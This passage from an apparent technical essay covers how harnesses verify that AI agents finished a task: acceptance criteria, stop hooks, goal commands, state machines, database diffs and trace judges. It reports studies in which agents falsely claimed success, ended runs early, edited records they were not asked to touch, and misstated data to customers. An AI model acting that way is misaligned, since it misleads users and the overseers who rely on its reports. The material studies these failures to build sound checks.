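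On Olympiads, however, 58.8% of tasks ended with a wrong answer, and VeriMAP accepted the wrong answer in 55.4% of all tasks. This is partly a selection effect, since the agents had a chance to correct the errors that the checks caught. Even so, a pass from VeriMAP on these problems was poor evidence that the answer was right.

VeriMAP is also harder to apply to a company issuing refunds, because it runs its functions on the output that the agent returns. In maths, that output is the work itself, but a payment agent's output only reports the work, so the planner would have to write a function that queries the refunds table.

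### When the list itself is incomplete

If VeriMAP's planner omits a subtask for the refund, it won't write a verification function for it either. Every function passes, and every agent has done what the plan required. The same can happen with a feature list or a sprint contract. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a site for which Claude had written 154 tests, but none covered the core flow.

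*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) measured the effect of leaving one requirement out of a specification. Fourteen models wrote DNS resolvers, the programs that look up internet addresses, from a security specification. All 42 programs failed a check for a protection that the specification didn't mention. After the researchers added one paragraph requiring it and had the models write the programs again, 13 of 38 failed. The failure rate on a control check, for something the specification already covered, stayed at 24%. Two models still failed the check for the added requirement every time, so writing a requirement down doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet it.

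Some evidence suggests that models are bad at noticing such gaps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". When the models judged one word at a time, their F1 score, which is 1 when no items are missed or wrongly included, was 0.60 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. When they had to list all the words that fit, the scores were 0.26 and 0.48. Models reviewing answer keys with planted errors found wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After false alarms on error-free keys were subtracted, the detection rates were 0.30 for added items and 0.09 for missing ones, and the rate for missing items was not clearly above zero.

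These results don't transfer directly to acceptance criteria, because an answer missing from a key makes a check too strict, while a requirement missing from a list makes it too lenient. When the models in this study wrote tests for code, the tests were too strict and accepted only 19–42% of correct solutions, because the models had invented requirements. The main experiments also gave the models no time to reason. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing almost vanished on tasks with a simple rule, though its test suites did not improve. The study supports the view that omissions from a list are hard to notice, but it doesn't show how often a model leaves a requirement out of acceptance criteria.

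*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports better results for completeness. It tested small, older models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, and most of their specifications scored 4 for completeness but only 2 or 3 for fidelity. However, a high completeness score is reliable only if the reader can notice what is missing.

### Finding the missing requirement

The easiest remedy is to compare the list with the original request. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding over several turns of conversation, requires a checklist to be revised if it omits a core requirement, misstates one, invents one, keeps one that a later message has replaced, or contains an item too vague to verify. The reviewer should take each phrase of the request, such as "refund me", and look for a criterion that covers it. This turns the search for a gap into a series of small judgements, which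 Chen and colleagues found models to be better at, although they did not test this procedure. It can't find the June trip, because the request doesn't mention it.

A second author might catch what the first one missed. Asking the same model again is not promising, because when Chen and colleagues had models produce candidates repeatedly and judge each one, the repaired lists were no better than those from a single attempt. A different model may miss different things. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, built a tool that shows criteria from up to four models side by side, but they do not claim that this makes the criteria more accurate. Anthropic's evaluator is also a second author of sorts, but nobody has published a comparison with and without its objections.

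Abbasi and colleagues' design also requires human approval. No criterion becomes final until a reviewer has selected, edited or regenerated it and submitted the result. The tool logs each decision, so it's clear who approved what. But approval doesn't ensure that the list is complete, since a person reading 200 plausible items will find it easier to remove a bad one than to think of a missing one. Reviewers would probably do better if they wrote down their own essential conditions before seeing the model's list. They could also test the list on a run they know to be incomplete, such as the cancellation with the missing $686. If that run passes, the list lacks a criterion.

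Only the user can supply some requirements. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, includes a sample prompt that tells the model to interview the user about edge cases and trade-offs before drafting a specification. Anthropic offers this as a suggestion, without measurements, but the interview can reveal wishes that are in neither the request nor the company's rules. The questions need to be specific. Asking "You have two trips booked; should the June one stay as it is?" settles what to do about the June trip, which the user would rarely mention if asked only "Is there anything else?"

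A travel company handles the same kind of cancellation many times a day, so its staff can write and approve the criteria once instead of putting every such question to every customer. The harness can then fill in the booking, card and amount for each run. When a customer complains about a run that passed every check, the staff can add the missing criterion for all later runs.

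## Deciding who may end the run

Acceptance criteria have no effect if a run can end without being checked against them. In the travel pipeline, the planner had the authority to end the run, but it relied on the messenger's report, and the messenger had never checked the refunds table. A termination condition must specify which agent or program may end the run and what evidence it must receive first.

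| What ends the run | Errors it invites |
|---|---|
| The worker announces that it has finished | It may stop early or on a false claim, because nobody else looks |
| A named agent has the final say, as ChatDev's CEO agent did after its prompts changed | It may believe another agent's false report, or never be satisfied and keep the run going |
| The agents agree that they have finished | They may agree too soon on the same false claim, or go on replying to each other without settling |
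| A program finds that a condition holds | It stops early if the condition leaves something out, and never stops if the agents have no way to satisfy it |
| A separate model judges that a condition holds | It may accept a false claim in the record it reads, or keep rejecting finished work |
| The run reaches a limit on steps, time or money | It may stop early, perhaps one step before the refund |

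Only a limit guarantees that the run will end, but reaching it does not show whether the work is complete. The other rules therefore need a limit as a backup, and the harness should record any run that reaches the limit as unfinished.

### Stop hooks and repeated sessions

A stop hook is a check that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to finish. When Claude ends its turn, Claude Code fires an event called Stop and passes the details to the hook, which might run a test suite or query a database. The hook then either lets Claude stop or sends it back to work. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends hooks for actions that must always happen, since an instruction in a prompt leaves the choice to the model.

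The hook can be a shell script, a web request, a call to an outside tool, a single prompt to a model, or a subagent that can read and search files. A user can therefore install an executable check, an LLM judge or a verifier agent at the same point. Anthropic still calls the subagent version experimental.

A broken stop hook may let the run end. If the hook calls an outside tool and Claude Code can't read the answer, Claude Code logs an error and continues as if the hook had allowed the run to end. When the same thing happens to a hook that guards a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call. A travel company that put its refund query in such a stop hook would have no check while the query service was down, and the customer's email would not show that the check was missing.

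A repeat-until-done loop, which developers call a Ralph loop or the "Ralph Wiggum" method, runs outside the agent's session. The harness starts an agent with the original request, the current state of the project, and an instruction to find and fix what is missing. When that agent stops, the harness starts another with the same instruction. A false claim to have finished does less damage because it ends only one pass, but the loop needs a cap or a separate check to stop it. In the travel pipeline, each new session would also have to query the refunds table before paying anything, to avoid a second refund.

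### The goal commands in Claude Code and Codex

OpenAI released the /goal command for its coding agent, Codex, on 30 April 2026 and made it generally available on 21 May (Vaughan, 2026, *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*). Anthropic's Claude Code has a command of the same name. Both let a user state a condition and leave the agent to work until it is met. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two companies released the command within days of each other but reached opposite conclusions about who may declare the work done.

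Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a loop with a separate judge:

1. The user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Claude starts work with the condition as its instruction.
2. Claude finishes a turn. If a subagent or a background command is still running, Claude Code postpones the evaluation.
3. Otherwise, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Anthropic's Haiku.
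4. That model returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason.
5. After "not yet met", Claude takes the reason as guidance and starts another turn. Either of the other verdicts clears the goal, and Claude Code records it as achieved or failed.

Postponing the evaluation matters when several agents share the work, because otherwise the judge could evaluate unfinished work while a subagent is still editing. But postponing it could also leave the run waiting on a subagent that has hung, so after 30 minutes Claude Code lists the running tasks and asks Claude to read their output and fix or stop any that are stuck.

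The judge has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test and can assess only what Claude has brought into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, such as "`npm test` exits 0", and to state what must not change along the way. A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but this is less dependable than a counter in the harness because the judge relies on Claude's reports of its progress against the limit. Claude Code stops the loop without a verdict if Claude answers the judge for several turns in a row without using a tool. Control then returns to the user, with the goal still set.

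In Codex, the model doing the work also decides when it has finished. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. After a turn, Codex may continue only if the goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending and the user has no message waiting. Its instructions require it to audit the work before marking the goal complete, comparing the objective with concrete evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that believing the work is "probably done" isn't enough. The model can mark a goal complete, but only the user or the system can pause it, clear it or stop it for lack of budget. When the budget runs out, the goal does not count as complete, and Codex should summarise its progress and name the next step.

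| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the goal is met | A separate, smaller model | The model that did the work |
| What the decider can see | The condition and the conversation | The conversation, plus anything it opens or runs |
| What happens when work stalls | The loop stops after several turns without tool use | A continuation turn without a tool call blocks the next automatic one |

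Claude Code's judge, like any LLM judge, would miss a refund that the tool accepted but never wrote to the database. Codex could query the refunds table, but it would first have to treat its own work as possibly wrong. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, but it was much easier to tune towards scepticism. Neither company gives an error rate for the decider in its description of the command.

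*StateAct* (2026) is a system for agents that operate a computer. When the main agent calls "finish", the system starts an independent checker with access to the machine but not to the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. The checker can read files, but its editing tools are blocked. It can return the work to the main agent up to three times.

With either goal command, a careful condition makes up for some of what the decider lacks. For the travel pipeline, the condition could require a query of the refunds table, run after the last change, that shows one refund of $686 for the booking. Claude would then have to put the query result where the judge can read it, and Codex would have a specific audit to perform. Naming the results that don't count also helps. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that /goal more than once returned "no bugs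 found" when the security firm searched heavily audited open-source code. The firm treats this as an intermediate result and states in the goal that the agent should keep going.

### Context anxiety

If the worker decides when to stop, quirks of the model can end the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work when, by its own estimate, it was nearing the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". In effect, such a run ended when the model estimated that it was running out of space, whether or not it had done what the user asked.

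The obvious remedy was compaction, in which the harness summarises the earlier conversation to free up space and the same agent continues from the shortened version. Sonnet 4.5 still finished early too often for compaction alone to give good results on long tasks. Anthropic attributes this to compaction preserving continuity instead of giving the agent a clean slate. Perhaps the model finishes early because it can still infer from the summary that it is deep into a long job, but nobody has published a test of that.

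A context reset did work. The harness cleared the context window and started a new agent with a file that recorded the state of the work and the next steps. Because the new agent had no long history, it did not rush to finish. Resets made the harness slower and more complicated, used more tokens, and relied on the hand-off file. A file that recorded only "booking cancelled, refund calculated" could lead the next agent to email the customer. Fresh sessions had already tended to mistake earlier progress for a finished job, a problem Anthropic's feature lists were meant to prevent.

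With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Its engineers first wrote that the new model had "largely removed" the tendency to end runs early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later reported that the tendency was gone and that the resets had become "dead weight". These claims rest on the engineers' observations, without published counts of early endings. Running the same long tasks with and without resets would help show whether a harness still needs them.

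A check at the end would have caught the runs that ended early but might not have fixed them. If the harness sends an agent back to work in the same context window, that window is still nearly full, which is what made the agent stop early.

### Does making agents continue finish the job?

The developers of Zenith, a harness for long-running agents, tested this on eight long tasks. These included building a browser game, rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language, improving a chess engine and reproducing the experiments in two research papers. They compared five harnesses, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

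- one session, in which the agent decides when it has finished;
- a Ralph loop, capped by a number of passes or a time limit;
- a Ralph loop with a fixed list of work written at the start, whose items the worker marks as done;
- a version that plans each milestone only when it begins, and needs an independent tester's approval to move on;
- Zenith, in which an orchestrator can also change the plan, add workers or testers, and decide when to stop.

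The plain Ralph loop beat the single session on every task. On the Git task, its score rose from 0.16 after the first pass to 0.27 after the 36th, though it stalled or fell at times. So the first session had left work undone, but the scores didn't clearly show when to stop. The fixed list of work did worse than the plain loop on every task taken from an outside source. The developers blame stale plans and workers who marked unfinished items as done.

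Zenith had the best average rank at less than half the Ralph loop's cost per task. It produced the best run on five of the eight tasks, and the Ralph loop did on the other three. But Zenith's developers were comparing their own product with simpler rivals, and two of the tasks were their own. Average ranks also hide the size of the differences, and counting wins by the best observed run favours a harness with erratic results. The finding about repeated passes is more convincing than Zenith's ranking because it favours a rival method. But a higher score after more passes doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding omissions and how much from improving existing work.

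In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared seven harnesses, none of them their own. Their 274 general tasks are divided into separately checked parts, and programs inspect the final files and application state. Across ten models, 50.81% of runs scored at least 0.80 out of 1, but only 26.22% passed every part. Many runs therefore ended with most of the work done but something missing.

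The harness affected how often runs completed all the work. With the model GLM-5.3, 22.26% of runs passed every part in Codex, compared with 35.77% in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. No harness was best for all ten models. The researchers sorted the errors in a sample of runs into six categories, and verification errors were the most frequent. But 403 of 1,400 fully successful runs also contained an error, so an error label alone is a poor predictor of the outcome.

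An agent can check its work and still miss an omission. In one pair of runs, the model GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect application documents from participants, one of whom had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. In the Hermes harness, it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It then verified the downloaded files and found nothing wrong. In the Goose harness, it kept both documents. The agent in Hermes could have caught its mistake only by checking what the participant had sent, because the declaration was not among the files it had downloaded.

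Longer runs didn't reliably succeed either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness made about 38 model requests per task, while the other six harnesses averaged between 9 and 15. Nanobot cost nearly three times as much as OpenClaw but passed every part of only 24.82% of tasks, compared with 31.02% for OpenClaw. Of the 85 Nanobot runs with more than 40 requests, 19 were fully successful. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once and compared whole harnesses, so their results can't isolate the effect of a stopping rule. The results do show that current systems often leave work unfinished and that spending more does not reliably fix this.

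### Making the harness enforce the rule

A harness can enforce the rule "no run may be marked done before its check has passed" by keeping the run's status in a field that no agent can write to, so no agent has to remember the rule. The status starts as "working". When an agent claims to have finished, the harness changes it to "checking" and runs the check. A pass changes it to "done", and a failure returns it to "working". If the run reaches a limit or the check never returns a result, the status becomes "stopped unfinished". The harness permits no other changes, so the messenger's claim that everything is done can only start a check. A broken check can't approve the run by default, which was possible with the stop hook.

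This is a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. Its advantage is that a program can examine every possible path through it. The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic, which *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses to check agents' traces. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G ("always") and U ("until"). The rule becomes

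$$(\neg\,\text{done}\ \ U\ \ \text{passed})\ \lor\ G\,\neg\,\text{done}.$$

"Done" must stay false until the check passes. If the check never passes, "done" stays false permanently, so a run that hits its limit and stops unfinished hasn't broken the rule.

AgentVerify applies this approach to language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the method as placing the model inside a finite-state machine as a "non-deterministic oracle". The checker considers every move the machine allows at each of the model's choices, without predicting which one the model will make. If no path reaches "done" without a pass, the rule holds even for a model that always claims success. AgentVerify's rules cover the use of memory, tools and skills, and when a person must step in.

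*Agentproof* (2026) runs a similar check before deployment on workflows built with four common agent frameworks. It extracts a graph of the possible steps and looks for forbidden routes, dead ends and exits that no path can reach. A dead end or an unreachable exit can leave a run with no proper way to finish, so the method can catch some runs that would never end as well as some that would end too early. Of the 18 workflows chosen for the test, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval, though those figures don't show how common the faults are elsewhere. The check took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps, so there is little reason to skip it.

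Even when the proof is sound, the guarantee covers only the routes in the model of the pipeline. If the messenger can email the customer before the refund check, it can tell the customer that the trip is refunded while the official status is still "working". To prevent this, the company would need a second rule that holds the email until the check has passed.

A pass can also go out of date. If an agent changes a booking after the check, the formula above still holds because the check did once pass. The harness should therefore return the status to "working" after any change. Even that isn't enough if the change happens while the check is running. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs a similar case. A booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the request. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June,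 and the agent books the old one. A verifier that takes several seconds to reach a verdict can also base it on outdated information.

One solution is to lock the data while an agent works on it. Another is to compare what the agent read with the current data and reject its result if they differ. Khan gives machine-checked proofs that versions of both prevent actions based on out-of-date information. In Khan's tests, locking used 1.6 to 2.3 times as many tokens, while the comparison added about 8% on one workload. For the travel company, the second method would mean giving the booking and refund records a version number, saving it when the check starts, and accepting a pass only if the number hasn't changed.

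None of these methods shows that the check itself is right. A check written as a program gives repeatable verdicts, but *VReAct* (2026) points out that this doesn't make them correct. If the travel company's check looks only for the status "cancelled", the harness will run it every time, in the right order and on current data, and still mark the run without the $686 refund as done.

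## Checking the result with tests and state queries

What an executable check has to examine depends on what the agents had to produce.

| Check | How it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs one function and compares the output with the expected one | Functions that work alone but not together |
| End-to-end test | Carries out a user's whole task in the running product | Anything off the tested path |
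| Database comparison | Compares the final records with the required ones | A misleading message to the customer |
| File or schema check | Confirms that a file exists, opens, and has the right fields and types | A well-formed file with wrong contents |
| Re-running an experiment | Repeats the claimed procedure in the environment the agent left behind | A wrong conclusion drawn from a run that works |

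*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate old desktop software, describes one task whose check requires a file with exact contents, and others, in a dental records program, whose checks compare the database before and after the run. The type of a stored value matters as well as the value itself. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a run whose result looked correct to the user although a stored field had the wrong type. In the travel database, a refund stored as the text "686" might display properly, but the program that pays refunds might skip it.

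### A check for the cancelled trip

In this pseudocode, `before` is the copy of the data taken before the run, `after` is the data at the end, and `refund_due` is the amount the company worked out in advance.

```
check(task, before, after):
    trip = before.bookings[task.booking_id]

    status  = after: SELECT status FROM bookings WHERE id = trip.id
    refunds = after: SELECT amount, card FROM refunds WHERE booking = trip.id
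    emails  = after: SELECT recipient, amount FROM sent_mail
                     WHERE booking = trip.id AND kind = "cancellation"

    allowed = [ bookings:  "status" changed in row trip.id,
                refunds:   one row added for trip.id,
                sent_mail: one row added for trip.id ]
    extra   = diff(before, after, ignore = ["updated_at"]) - allowed

    return { "booking cancelled":    status  == ["cancelled"],
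             "one correct refund":   refunds == [(task.refund_due, trip.card)],
             "email sent":           emails  == [(trip.email, task.refund_due)],
             "nothing else changed": extra   == [] }
```

The run passes only if all four lines are true. For the failed cancellation, the refunds query returns an empty list, so the check reports that the refund is missing and that the other three conditions hold. Comparing the whole list, instead of searching for one matching row, also catches a second refund of $686. If a query crashes or times out, the result should be "unknown", which the harness must not treat as a pass.

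The `diff` step follows *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), which applied the method to 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its program saves every table before and after the run and sorts the changes into rows added, deleted and modified. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, the required field values and the expected number of such changes. The task fails if any change matches no assertion, unless that change affects only ignored fields, such as timestamps.

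This strictness can cause false rejections. If cancelling a booking also deducts loyalty points, every correct run will fail until somebody adds that change to the allowed list. In a live database, other customers' bookings will also show up as changes. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the data. The travel company could instead record which run made each change and examine only the changes made by the run being checked.

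The comparison should also cover access rights and settings, not just business records. The harness in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) does this, so it could detect an agent that had raised its own refund limit. Before the experiment, the researchers planted known damage in each type of database and confirmed that the comparison found it.

### Changes nobody asked for

Comparing the whole database can be worthwhile even when three queries cover everything the customer requested, because such queries can miss errors. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) describes a task in which an IT change needed a review board's approval and the agent should have stopped to wait for it. The environment's own SQL checks looked at whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change still had the right status.

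Three models that Khurdi had held back for the final test caused damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of them, the agent left the status alone but edited something else, such as the change's description, its implementation plan or the incident's work notes. The SQL checks passed all 18 because a query on two columns can't detect a change in a third, but comparing the whole database caught them. It's debatable whether an edited work note counts as damage, and Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke it, so 18 in 20 isn't a general miss rate. Across all seven models he reports on for this task, the SQL checks missed 19 of 39 damaging runs.

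The damage was also intermittent. Claude Opus 4.6 caused it in 5 of 32 runs of this task, and no model caused it in every run of any task. A clean trial run is therefore a poor reason to skip the comparison in later runs.

### Reusing a check on the next case

A check that works for the Lisbon trip must also work for the next customer's trip, so it can't contain the Lisbon booking number or the figure $686. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, tested whether checks written by language models survive this kind of reuse. One task required an agent to reassign a plot of land in a project tracker without changing the plot's status, which was "Active" when the model wrote the check. One program the model wrote required the final status to be "Active". When the researchers changed the initial status to "Dormant", this program rejected runs that correctly preserved it and accepted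 one that wrongly set it to "Active". Another program by the same model compared the final status with the initial one and was right both times.

Such mistakes were uncommon. Of the 172 programs that judged every original case correctly, 163 still did so after the researchers changed a relevant detail. The prompt had told the models to read such details from the initial state, so a model without that instruction might do worse. The pseudocode above also takes the card and email address from `before`, so that the check still works if they change.

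### DeployBench: re-running the experiment

Installing research software shows why a check may have to run the product, because a program can start without errors and still be unable to do what its users need. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set agents 51 installation tasks. For each, the agent received a paper, its published code and a fresh Linux machine, and had to install whatever one of the paper's experiments required. Twenty-five tasks came from AI, 19 from computer systems and 7 from scientific computing. Ten used code released between 2011 and 2018, which often needed repairs to work with current tools. Agents had 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task.

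Once the agent stops, a verifier it has never seen re-runs a small version of the experiment. The verifier has two layers:

- Layer 1 applies the same rules to every task and searches the log for common breakdowns, such as missing packages, compilation errors, crashes and lack of memory.
- Layer 2 is specific to the task and checks that the experiment produced the expected files, output or running service.

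For AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models, the verifier runs the repository's own training script on 64 examples for three steps. To pass, the script must run on the GPU without crashing and write new output files, including one from the component that distinguishes AdaLoRA. The check takes minutes and shows that the software runs, but does not confirm the accuracy reported in the paper.

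Wang and colleagues also built a working installation for every task and turned it into a script. When they ran the scripts on fresh machines, all 51 installations passed. The verifier therefore accepts at least one working installation per task, but this check doesn't measure how often it would accept a broken one.

They tested five models in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with one run per task.

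| Model | Tasks solved | Runs the agent ended itself | Of those, failed | Failed but reported "SUCCESS" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 31 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 32 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 45 | 42 | 17 |

In 161 of the 255 runs, the agent itself decided that it had finished, but the installation failed the check in 102 of those. Agents had to record their result as a success, a partial success or a failure. In the 102 failed runs, the agent recorded a success 60 times and a partial success 32 times. At most 58 claims of success across the 161 runs were true, so at least half were false.

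Most of these agents had tested something. With AdaLoRA, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's package, wrote a small test around a toy model, saw it pass and reported success. The paper's training script then failed because a library it needed was missing. The toy model didn't use that library, so the agent's test couldn't have revealed the problem.

The prompt partly explains this. It asked agents to run "a simple smoke test", such as a small demo, and told them not to run the full experiments, so a report of "SUCCESS" may have meant only that the demo worked. The 60 cases are still false successes by the verifier's standard, but they don't show that the agents would have ignored a stricter criterion if given one. An obvious thing to try is telling the agent which script must run and what files it must produce.

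### Which check to run first

When every check must pass, a single failure settles the verdict, and the harness can skip the rest. Suppose check A costs $c_A$ and fails a run with probability $p_A$, and check B has cost $c_B$ and probability $p_B$. If failures are independent, running A first costs $c_A + (1-p_A)c_B$ on average, and running B first costs $c_B + (1-p_B)c_A$. It is cheaper to start with A if

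$$\frac{p_A}{c_A} > \frac{p_B}{c_B}.$$

For example, a file check that takes one second and rejects 10% of runs should come before a ten-minute experiment that rejects half of them. Running them in that order takes 541 seconds on average, compared with 600.5 seconds in the reverse order. The time saved grows with the share of runs that the file check rejects.

| Layer, from cheap to costly | What a pass rules out | What may still be wrong |
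|---|---|---|
| The run has a final status, and its files or records exist | A crash or a missing output | The contents |
| Fields and types match the schema | Missing fields, or text in place of a number | The values |
| One query per criterion | A criterion that the final state doesn't meet | Changes elsewhere |
| Comparison of the whole state | Unrequested changes that are still there at the end | Faults that appear only in use |
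| End-to-end test or repeated experiment | A product that fails on the tested path | Other paths, and what the agents told the user |

Passing a lightweight check can be weak evidence of success. In DeployBench, Layer 1, which checks for common breakdowns, caught 82 of the 181 failures. Layer 2 rejected 99 of the 173 runs that passed Layer 1, so only 43% of those installations worked.

The resource-intensive layers may also need a separate copy of the system. Repeating a cancellation on the live database could pay the customer twice. Even a check that should only read data can change it by mistake. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) traces wrong scores to a benchmark's checker that wrote the reference solution into the database and left it there. Giving the checker read-only access would prevent this.

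### What the final state doesn't show

Sometimes the correct final state is the same as the initial state. If the fare rules forbid a refund, a good agent refuses and changes nothing, but an agent that does nothing leaves the same state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in $\tau$-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. In such cases, the check also has to examine the agent's reply.

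The final state also doesn't show how the agents reached it. They may have skipped an identity check, misled the customer about the rules, or tried a forbidden action that the system blocked. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) therefore grades the trace separately from the database. Only 200 of its 555 tasks have any condition on the final state.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) defines a "corrupt success" as a run that reaches the correct final state but breaks the rules on the way. Advani points out that no run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success ends in the wrong state. A perfect database check would therefore catch every false success but no corrupt successes.

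Cao and colleagues ran three models on $\tau$-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times each. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts, with the company policy and the known solution in front of it. It answered six yes-or-no questions about each run:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did the actions it claimed match its tool calls?
- Did it report data accurately?
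- Did it respect the user's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the user's questions?

Under the stricter score, a run that passed the benchmark still counts as a success only if all six answers are "yes".

| Model | Retail: benchmark score → stricter score | Airline: benchmark score → stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

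Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi under the benchmark's scoring but lower under the stricter scoring.

Some of these cases would matter a lot to a real airline. In one, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a Gold member when it handed her case to a human colleague. GPT-5 left the database unchanged, as the benchmark required, but the colleague might well have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In another, Kimi booked the correct flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

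The percentages depend on GPT-5 as the judge, and GPT-5 was also one of the agents judged. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with it on 124. They also confirmed 89.3% of a random sample of 150 of its other findings. These checks are good evidence that most of the flagged runs contained a violation, but they don't show how many violations the judge missed, because the researchers don't report a similar review of the runs it passed. If GPT-5 tends to overlook its own kinds of mistake, its 27% is too low.

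The stricter score also treats every violation alike, so leaving out an exception when explaining a fare rule counts as much as charging the wrong amount. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows how widely violations can vary in seriousness. Its tool, AgentPex, uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the trace against them. In one airline run with a perfect benchmark score, it found that the agent had never looked up two bookings again after cancelling them, which matters if a cancellation can fail silently. It also flagged the agent's remark that the new itinerary "makes more sense". Before acting on such findings, an operator has to decide which violations are serious enough to fail a run.

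Programs can check some of these rules without a judge. The harness could compare the membership level in a hand-off note with the customer's profile, or the departure time in a message with the flight record. The email test in the pseudocode checks the refund amount this way. If the message is free text, a program must first extract the figure.

### Reports, designs and open research

Some work has no required final state to compare the result with, so no query can establish that a market report is sound, that a building design suits its users, or that a research project has reached the right answer. A program can still check parts of such work, such as whether a design file opens, contains the required rooms and stays within the permitted area. If a research result came from code, the harness can re-run the code and compare its output with the numbers in the paper.

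For reports, the most useful partial check is to verify the sources. A program can check whether each cited work exists and whether its title, authors and year are right, but a person or language model has to read the work to decide whether it supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all the citations that models gave were real, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. The judge, GLM-5.1, read only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

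The lookup itself can fail. An early version of the OpenBioRQ check counted a source as invented whenever the database refused a request because of too much traffic, which overstated the number of invented sources more than tenfold. The corrected version records failed lookups as a third result and retries them.

A real source may also have little to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the valid citations from one research system, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. A rival system's developers ran that audit, but the problem is easy to check for. Conversely, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for research agents test whether a source supports a claim but not whether the cited web address exists.

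When several agents write a report together, a checker can also look for where an error came in. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compare sentences from the final report with the research agents' notes and with a list of the sources they had verified. If a sentence departs from the notes, the writing agent introduced the error. A sentence that matches the notes may still be wrong, because the research agent may have misread the source.

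These checks all start from the report's claims and citations, so none would reveal that the report had left out the most important study on its subject. To find such an omission, a checker needs either a list of the questions or sources the report must cover or an independent search of the literature.

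## Checking by reading the trace

Giving the trace to a second model and asking whether the job is done is much easier than writing a database query or setting up a repeated experiment for each kind of task. Advani calls using a second model this way the standard way to monitor agents. *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which contains the task, the trace, and instructions for the judge to be neutral, look for errors, and give an explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE".

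A judge that reads the trace has only what the agents wrote and what their tools returned. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the mistakes judges made when reading traces from phone apps. Some judges rejected finished work because the change never appeared on screen, as when an agent deletes an item from a database. Others accepted unfinished work because a screen looked like the right one, or because they overlooked part of the task or a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". More careful reading could prevent many of the false acceptances, but it can't reveal a change that the trace doesn't show. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Both comparison judges passed the run, and only a check of the machine's media store revealed the extra clips.

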